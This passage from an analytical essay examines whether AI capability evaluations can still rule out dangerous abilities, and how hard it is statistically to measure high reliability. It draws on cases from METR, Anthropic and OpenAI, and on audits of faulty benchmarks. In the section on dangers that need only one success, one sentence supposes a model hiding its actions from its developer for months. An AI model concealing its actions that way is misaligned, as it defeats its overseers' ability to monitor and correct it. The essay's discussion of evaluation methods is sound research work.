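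METR's evaluations of later Anthropic models rely less on its own tasks. In June, METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with 38 hard tasks, so it also considered how the model failed. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is a kind of upper bound, based on researchers' judgement of the model's weaknesses rather than on a score.

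For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few evaluations of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research was unlikely but said it was uncertain about this. Such a judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a test result.

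In the autumn Anthropic gave METR much more internal information, but the public saw little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. With the additional information, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic about the models of July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

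When a decision rests on expert judgement, it can also be unclear what result would have changed it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in biology by having teams of experts use it to plan difficult projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next biology threshold, but objects that the company never said how high the numbers would have to be. Without a figure chosen in advance, models could pass the threshold through a series of modest improvements, none of which seems to cross it.

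Some tests could rule out dangerous capabilities for longer. In a trial with Opus 4.6, biology experts used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their instructions averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic treated anything above 1.8 as ruling out the next level of danger. The company had lowered that limit from 4.5 after further analysis, which made it easier to rule the danger out, but 6.6 exceeds both limits.

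### "Cannot rule out"

In February 2026, OpenAI also found that it could no longer set an upper bound on cybersecurity capability, but it drew a different conclusion. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

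OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that past attacks causing severe harm required three skills, and that OpenAI tests each with a separate benchmark. Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench tests whether it can do so consistently in real web applications. Cyber Range tests whether it can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network.

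OpenAI regards passing all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Passing is not sufficient partly because the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack and lack much of the clutter of a real network. Every earlier model had failed at least one benchmark, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI said it could not rule out High capability and applied the corresponding safeguards.

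A hypothetical example shows why a pass may leave so much doubt. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that any model with the capability would pass the test. A pass raises the probability to 36% if a fifth of models without the capability would also pass, but only to 12% if four fifths would. A failure lowers it to zero in both cases. As models improve generally, more of those without the capability pass, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of danger and the test rules out fewer models.

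OpenAI's approach weakens Chan's first premise, since it shows that a developer can release a model without an upper bound at the relevant level if it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI still needed an upper bound at the next level. It could release GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards for High capability only if it believed that the model was not Critical.

Six months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for a new model, Astra. A Critical model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did so before it knew whether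 Astra was Critical, because it could not set an upper bound on the model's capability.

### Ruling a capability in

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which came largely from expert-led tests on real software. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to gain full control of the system from an ordinary account.

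Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one, because a few well-documented successes can be enough. To rule a capability out, an evaluator has to show that the model would fail even with better tools, more time or a more skilful user. A suite that is too easy to set an upper bound on a model's abilities can therefore still show that the model has a particular capability. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network.

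A perfect score can be misleading if the model saw the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers, so it made a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process.

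The new version is also some evidence against Chan's fourth premise. People keep finding vulnerabilities in important software, so evaluators in this field have a steady supply of realistic new tasks. But a test made from vulnerabilities people have already found cannot show how far beyond them a model could go.

Chan acknowledges that better tests would not always restore an upper bound. Developers have used such bounds to show that their models are not yet dangerous. If models keep improving, they will eventually be dangerous, and an accurate test should not show otherwise. In August, OpenAI could not tell whether its tests were too easy or Astra was too capable. By September it had concluded that Astra was that capable, so even a harder suite would not have ruled out the danger.

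## The argument that required reliability sets the limit

Chan's argument is about the hardest tasks a model can do. Critics reply that many users care more about how often a model succeeds at ordinary tasks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many uses require a model to succeed far more than half the time.
2. At those success rates, current models fail on much shorter tasks than their 50% time horizons suggest.
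3. Evaluators already have tasks of that shorter length, or can build them easily.
4. A suite that has nothing left to measure at 50% can therefore still separate models at the success rate that matters.

The strong form of the argument is that there is no measurement wall and evaluators have chosen the wrong reliability threshold. The weak form is only that a suite's ceiling depends on the threshold, so the suite may remain useful for one purpose after it has become useless for another. The weak form follows almost directly from the curve METR fits. The strong form also depends on reliability staying low while models get better at hard tasks.

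The first premise depends on who checks the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably. Some evidence suggests that the best models still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

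### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR's estimates support the second premise. The table gives its estimates for four models, including the GPT-5 and o3 figures that the LessWrong user tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's estimates for a given model vary somewhat between publications.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
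| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | about 27 minutes | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |

Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon close to TH1.1's 16-hour ceiling, but its 80% horizon was in the middle of the suite's range. TH1.1 has 115 tasks that take a person between four minutes and eight hours, so METR had far more evidence around the 80% horizon than around the 50% horizon.

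In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI used this gap to help explain why AI had not automated most ten-minute tasks, although the best model then had a 50% horizon of about an hour. That model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gave a horizon of less than one minute. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or more, but says the right figure is unclear.

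Reliability was only one of its three explanations. The others were the narrow range of METR's tasks and the context that many everyday tasks require. For example, a model that writes good emails may still be unable to answer one about a job because it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job. Requiring a higher success rate on METR's tasks would not measure this lack of context.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens in the table, but much of the widening may come from fitting a separate slope for each model. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by about two minutes. With the shared slope, which predicted best in METR's tests, the ratio between the two horizons is a little over 5 for every model. The 80% horizon then ranks the models exactly as the 50% horizon does, so it adds no information about which model is more reliable.

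Small improvements can also lengthen an 80% horizon considerably over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. They conclude that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more basic problem with the strong form of the argument is that a stricter threshold may only delay the point at which models outgrow a suite. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. If that holds, and horizons double every 131 days, the delay is about ten months when the 50% horizon is 5 times as long as the horizon at the stricter threshold, and about 14 months when it is 10 times as long. At 99%, the formula gives a delay of two to four years, depending on the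 slope, but nobody has measured horizons at that level well enough to rely on this estimate.

### How errors build up over a task

High reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks because one uncorrected error can spoil the result. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent cannot repair them, it completes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). To reach 90%, it would have to get 99.9% of steps right, which means making a tenth as many errors.

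Real errors are not independent. An agent may misunderstand one task and make mistakes throughout, then do another perfectly. Suppose it makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% of the tasks. An agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. If it got 1% of steps wrong but repaired nine out of ten of those errors, it would complete about 90% of the tasks.

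METR's horizons do not fit a constant error rate either. If every minute's worth of human work carried the same small risk of a fatal error, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 80% horizons in the table above are between a fifth and an eleventh of the 50% horizons. This suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which is consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its horizon and always failed others.

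Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied how success falls with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally between four ranges of human working time. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler scaffold, the average success rate on a single attempt was:

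| Human working time | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent only four to eight actions, while software tasks of similar length took 15 to 25.

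Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, and blame errors that lead to further errors. But correlation on its own has the opposite effect. In the example above, it raised the success rate from 37% to 57%. Their evidence for the faster fall is also weak. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are four times as long as the shortest ones, and raise its success rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. This predicts 33%, and the model scored 22%. The same calculation for all ten models predicts too low a score for eight of them. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to score 74% and scored 85%.

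Longer tasks may have harder steps. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it had completed the first part of the task 1% of the time on the shortest tasks and 25% of the time on the longest. Slowly accumulating errors would not explain so many failures at the start.

The study also gives some support to Chan's side, because a difference between models showed up only on harder tasks. Four models scored between 93% and 95% on the shortest tasks, too close to rank. On the longest tasks, three of them scored 80% to 83%, while GLM-4.5 Air, which had come first on the shortest, scored 67%.

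### Consistency across repeated attempts

Researchers who run each task several times often also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A model with an 80% chance of success on each of four independent attempts has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%.

The 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that analysts focus too much on what models can do and too little on what they do consistently. It lists ten recent benchmarks on which the best models do badly. On one, TaxBench, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded at 78% of tax tasks on a single attempt but at only 29% on all five attempts. On another, which simulates customer support at a financial company, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 37% of tasks on a single attempt and 21% on all four.

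These two results describe different kinds of unreliability. If GPT-5.5 had the same 37% chance on every customer-support task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 2% of them. The actual 21% means it handled some tasks dependably and usually failed at the rest. A company that knew which tasks the model handled dependably could safely hand those over. On TaxBench, 29% is almost exactly 0.78^5, the result expected if the model had the same 78% chance on every task. Such a close match would be unusual if the tasks varied in difficulty, so the 29% may have been calculated from the average rather than measured.

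Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The second was τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, from which they used only the 26 airline customer-service tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

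Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1. A model with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, although its accuracy is the same.

The models became much more accurate over the 24 months, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right, but their results still varied between attempts, and many of these models did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

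This gives some support to the strong form of the argument, but part of the slow progress may come from the measure itself. A model that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency on it. If its successor solves that task half the time, the score drops to 0. That could also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score is higher for agents that take the same actions and use similar resources each time, so an agent that always succeeds but by different routes scores lower.

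Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept it for a model that never fails, but argue that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks, so models will keep failing some tasks and reliability will be worth measuring for a long time. This argument does not help evaluators who can no longer write harder benchmarks.

### Humanity's First Exam

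The newest models did much better on a test of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The team kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and at least three out of four people got it right. They selected the variants with a similar test on models.

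Each model answered every question six times. From the number of correct answers, c, the team calculated the chance that four attempts chosen from the six would all be correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong answer in six lowers a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or 1/3. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right in a row.

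The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The stricter score separated the models better, as the fourth premise predicts. On single attempts, Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points if we treat the errors in the two models' scores as independent. On the stricter score, Astra led by 11.9 points, with a margin of 7.7. The benchmark could therefore distinguish two models that were almost tied on single attempts, without harder questions.

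But there may not be much left to measure at the top. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the stricter measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, so the newer model's shortfall is less than half the older one's. GPT-6.2 Astra is also very consistent, getting 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times. Most of its failures come from a few questions that it gets wrong every time. Across all the models, such questions account for about half of the shortfall.

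The team chose questions that models had failed, so the scores do not show how reliable the models are on everyday questions. About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. A company that uses a model only for text would see fewer of these failures. For each of the nine best models, the stricter score was higher on text-only families than on families with images.

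The results also don't show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, which is below the best models' scores on the full set. Nobody tested people on all four questions in a family or asked them to repeat their answers. A person with an independent 90.8% chance on each of 16 answers would get them all right 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes would cluster on particular questions.

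### Dangers that need only one success

High reliability is the wrong standard for some of the dangers that upper bounds are supposed to rule out. An attacker who uses a model to break into a computer network may be able to try again after each failure, and can usually see when an attack has worked. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

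For this purpose, evaluators need to know what a model can do occasionally, so models reach the suite's ceiling sooner than they do at 50%. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons imply a success curve with a slope of about 0.8. On that curve, its 10% horizon would be around 34 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1. This is a rough extrapolation, but GPT-5 came out five months before METR released the suite, so TH1.1 may never have been able to rule out a 10% chance of success on long tasks for the best models.

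Humanity's First Exam shows how much the required reliability matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest-ranked of the 18 models, had an estimated 18.6% chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right, but a 98.8% chance of getting at least one right. If one correct answer per family were enough, the test would have been saturated from the start.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less when the model fails the same tasks every time. In METR's data, most tasks were either always solved or always failed, so 100 attempts at one target may help much less than the calculation suggests. An attacker who can choose among many targets avoids part of this problem, because the model only has to succeed against one of them.

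Other dangers do depend on reliability. A model that had to hide its actions from its developer for months could fail through a single mistake. A project in biology might allow few attempts if each took weeks of laboratory work. In AI research, how much reliability matters depends on how easily the developer can check results. If a model solves a problem half the time and software can recognize a correct solution, four independent attempts will produce at least one about 94% of the time. If nobody can tell which solution is correct, the extra attempts help little.

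### Human reliability as the standard

People also fail at long tasks, so requiring a model to meet a fixed success rate of 80% or 99% may hold it to a higher standard than an employer would hold a person. In METR's experiments, people succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. By that measure, GPT-5 already had longer 50% and 80% horizons than the people who took part.

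One alternative is to fit the same kind of curve to the human results and find the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the human participants on tasks shorter than that length and less reliable on longer ones. For GPT-5, the crossing point was about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon.

Across models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. Judged against people, models were improving much faster than they appear to be on METR's usual chart.

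The measure becomes unstable as models approach human reliability. If h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and H and B are the same figures for people, the curves cross at a task length t given by

log t = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

As the slopes get closer, the denominator approaches zero, and a small change in either slope moves the crossing point a long way. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It was this large because the fitted curves for Opus 4.5 and for people were almost parallel and the model was ahead throughout the range METR had tested, and it does not mean the model could do a task of that length.

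The result also depends heavily on how well the people did. Epoch AI notes that some of them failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted. METR's pay scheme also gave them a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for a better-paid one. If properly motivated people could succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. The projected date for models to overtake people at every task length would move much less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

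## What it takes to measure high reliability

If evaluators judge models by a stricter success rate, they no longer need tasks that the best models cannot do. Measurement is still limited, though, because evaluators need hundreds of different tasks of each length, and almost none of those tasks can be faulty.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model attempts n independent tasks and passes them all. It may still have a failure rate above zero and have been lucky. If it fails a share q of all such tasks, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

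(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is nearly equal to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If a model passes every task in a suite, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tasks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that passes 30 tasks out of 30 could still fail about 10% of the time, and one that passes 300 out of 300 could still fail about 1%.

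In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa says that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, the number the rule gives. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Even if a model passed all of them and METR treated them as a single band, the bound on the failure rate would be 1.3%. The suite has 115 tasks between four minutes and eight hours long. That range spans about seven doublings, so with one band per doubling, METR would need about 2,100 tasks.

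A single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Success rate to establish | Tasks needed if the model passes all | Tasks needed if it fails one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

A suite of the minimum size is also unlikely to confirm 99% reliability unless the model is much more reliable than that. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 299 tasks only 22% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass them all 74% of the time.

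Some industries set targets that no test of this kind could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Confirming that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers in these industries also analyse how a system can fail, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. Nobody has an equally detailed account of how a language model fails, so AI evaluators depend more heavily on counting failures in trials.

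### Why repeating a task is not enough

Running 30 tasks ten times each produces as many results as running 300 different tasks once, but those results may contain much less evidence. For example, two models could both succeed 90% of the time. Model A has a 90% chance of solving each task, while Model B solves the same 90% of tasks every time and always fails the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
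| Variance between attempts at the same task | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.09 |
| Standard error, 30 tasks run once | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Standard error, 30 tasks run ten times | 1.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Standard error, 300 tasks run once | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score in the same way. For N tasks with K attempts each,

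(standard error)² = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts/K)/N

More attempts shrink only the second term. For Model B that term is already zero, so the extra 270 runs add nothing.

Repeated runs can also make a perfect score misleading. Suppose a model always fails 1% of the tasks in the wider population and always passes the rest. A random sample of 30 tasks has a 74% chance of including none of the tasks it fails, and the model would then pass all 300 runs, at ten runs per task.

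Real models fall between A and B. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, and K attempts at each of N tasks give about as much information as NK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts ρ between 0.59 and 0.95 on one programming benchmark. At those values, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are equivalent to between 31 and 48 independent results, and no number of attempts at those tasks would raise the equivalent above 51.

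In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models, each with three scaffolds, on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained a smaller share of the variance in success, 32%, and 65% remained after also accounting for the model and the scaffold. Repeating each task might therefore be more useful there. But each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, so the 65% also includes variance from tasks that one model would always fail and another would always solve.

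Varying a task slightly can reveal more than repeating it. Humanity's First Exam groups easy questions into families of four close variants, and a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. Kelly and colleagues estimate the correlation within a family at 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models, so the 544 questions provide as much information as roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it failed. The other three variants together produced only 11 failures, so running any one of them a hundred times would not have revealed the weakness.

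### Faulty tasks

Label noise barely affects a 50% horizon. If 2% of tasks reject correct solutions, a success rate of 50% becomes 49%. But the same noise makes a 99% horizon impossible to measure, because even a perfect model would score only 98% at every task length. As Kwa points out, METR would then estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The noise also hides differences between models. If a share b of tasks wrongly reject correct work, a model with a true failure rate of q appears to fail at a rate of

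b + (1 − b)q

If 2% of a suite's tasks are broken and every model fails them (b = 2%), a model that fails 1% of the sound tasks appears to fail 2.98% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of them appears to fail 2.10% of the time. The second model fails sound tasks a tenth as often, but its score is less than one percentage point higher.

Scorers can also be too lenient. If a scorer catches only half of a model's failures, a perfect score on n tasks gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n, and evaluators need 600 tasks to establish 99% reliability.

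Several audits from 2025 and 2026 found that far more than 1% of tasks were faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks, including the school arithmetic problems of SVAMP. OpenAI examined two sets of programming tasks taken from real software projects, SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

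In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all of Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers a selection of the exam's physics questions. *Veritas* (2026) tested the scorers of newer agent benchmarks, partly by giving the scorers deliberately flawed solutions.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Tasks at fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 30 (10%) | Bad question or wrong answer |
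| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 (59%) | Flawed tests or description |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 200 to 249 (27% to 34%) | Flawed tests or description |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1,143 revised (46%), 689 left uncertain (28%) | Error or doubt about the question, answer or explanation |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 99 | 16 (16%) | Wrong or physically impossible answer |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Full marks for a solution with a piece missing |
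| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | Different verdicts on identical answers |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | Accepts corrupted output |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified were ones that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. If the rest of the set was sound, 16% of all 500 problems were flawed, which is still high for a set that OpenAI created in 2024 by having three experts review every problem. The MCP-Atlas fault especially interferes with measuring consistency, because a scorer that changes its verdict makes a consistent model look erratic.

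The broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics, 14% in programming and 42% in tests of safety and alignment. The agent also makes mistakes. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently listed 21 faults, the agent had found 14 of them, and only 58% of its findings matched the list, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The overall rate is therefore a rough estimate. But even if the true rate were a quarter of that, about 6% of tasks would be faulty, which is too many to measure 99% reliability.

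### What cleaning a benchmark can achieve

Faulty tasks often hide genuine failures. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested on SVAMP averaged 18.8 recorded errors before the benchmark was cleaned and 4.3 afterwards. Faults in the benchmark accounted for more than three quarters of the apparent failures, but the models still got some simple arithmetic problems wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues propose "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%. They define a model's reliability frontier as the hardest such benchmark on which it makes no errors. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on ten of their fifteen benchmarks. But the cleaned sets contained between 100 and 274 questions, so by the rule of three even a perfect score on any one of them could not establish 99% reliability.

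Dan and colleagues carried out a more thorough repair of SWE-Bench Pro. By July 2026, frontier models had reached 80.3% on the original 731 tasks. The team then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, though for 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to the grading files. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642. The team had corrected the instructions for 27 tasks. Every system tested on the old version had failed 18 of these, and all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18 on the new version.

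Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks, but the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 98.4% to 99.8%. Even a clean suite of this size was too small to show that the model succeeds at least 99% of the time. The score may also be slightly too high, because the team used Opus 5's failed runs to help find tasks that needed repair.

Strong models make flawed tasks easier to repair. They reach parts of a task that weaker models never got to, and their reasonable solutions expose tests that are too strict. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how the saturation of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, revealed flaws and led to a corrected version. A saturated suite may therefore be a good starting point for a reliability suite.

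### Why the fitted curve cannot fill the gap

In principle, METR's curve offers a 99% horizon without any more tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon of 12 hours is about ten times the 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1 to 4. On a logistic curve, every further fourfold increase in the odds shortens the horizon by the same factor. Odds of 99 are 4^3.3, so the 99% horizon is

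12 hours/10.3^3.3 ≈ 20 seconds

Other reasonable assumptions give very different results. With the shared slope, the 99% horizon is about two minutes. In Barry's test for METR with no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% and 80% horizons implied a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

One of Barry's alternatives was a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. Drawn through the same two points, it would give a 99% horizon far below a billionth of a second. Barry also tried capping the success rate at 99.5%, loosely based on how often people fail trivial tasks. He had not considered the exact figure carefully, but it matters a great deal at this level, because a cap of 98.5% would make the 99% horizon zero.

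The 80% horizon comes from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. Kwa suggests a more flexible curve that must still fall as tasks get longer, but says METR has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

This also weakens METR's case for expecting the 99% horizon to rise at the same rate as the other two, because those two are taken from the same curve and would tend to rise together anyway.

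### Designing a suite for reliability

A suite for measuring 99% reliability would consist mainly of short tasks, because those are the ones models might complete 99% of the time. It would have at least 300 tasks in each length band, and preferably 500 to allow for one failure. Evaluators would draw the tasks from many kinds of work and add variants of each. They would choose tasks without regard to whether models had failed them, whereas Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models had failed.

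A team would also have to write far more tasks than it kept. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 complete families. They dropped 64 because too few people could solve the original question, then 115 because of ambiguity, wrong answers or problems with the variants or scoring, leaving 136. At the same rate, a team would need about 700 families to keep 300. The second round of cuts shows that a task can be faulty even when most people solve it.

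Careful auditing can bring some kinds of noise below 1%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a second AI model reviewed the answers that the scorer had marked wrong and found that about 3% of them, or 0.3% of all answers, were possibly correct. This check could not find wrong answers that the scorer had accepted. Evaluators can catch those by giving the scorer solutions with known defects, as *Veritas* did.

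Evaluators can also check labels with less work by using results they already have. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, according to an AI model that weighed the judgements of several others. Some of the errors came from older datasets, so a team that reuses saturated benchmarks can't assume their answers are correct. The method cannot flag a question that all the models answer in the same way.

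Human baselines take less time when tasks are short. Four people could each attempt 300 ten-minute tasks in a total of 200 hours, while a single attempt at each of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks would take at least 248 hours. Auditing tasks also takes time. The engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours judging possible faults in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task.

The advantage disappears as the tasks get longer. One human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If models become 99% reliable on short tasks, evaluators will need hundreds of long ones to find the new limit, and will face the rising costs that Chan describes.

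### What a high pass rate leaves open

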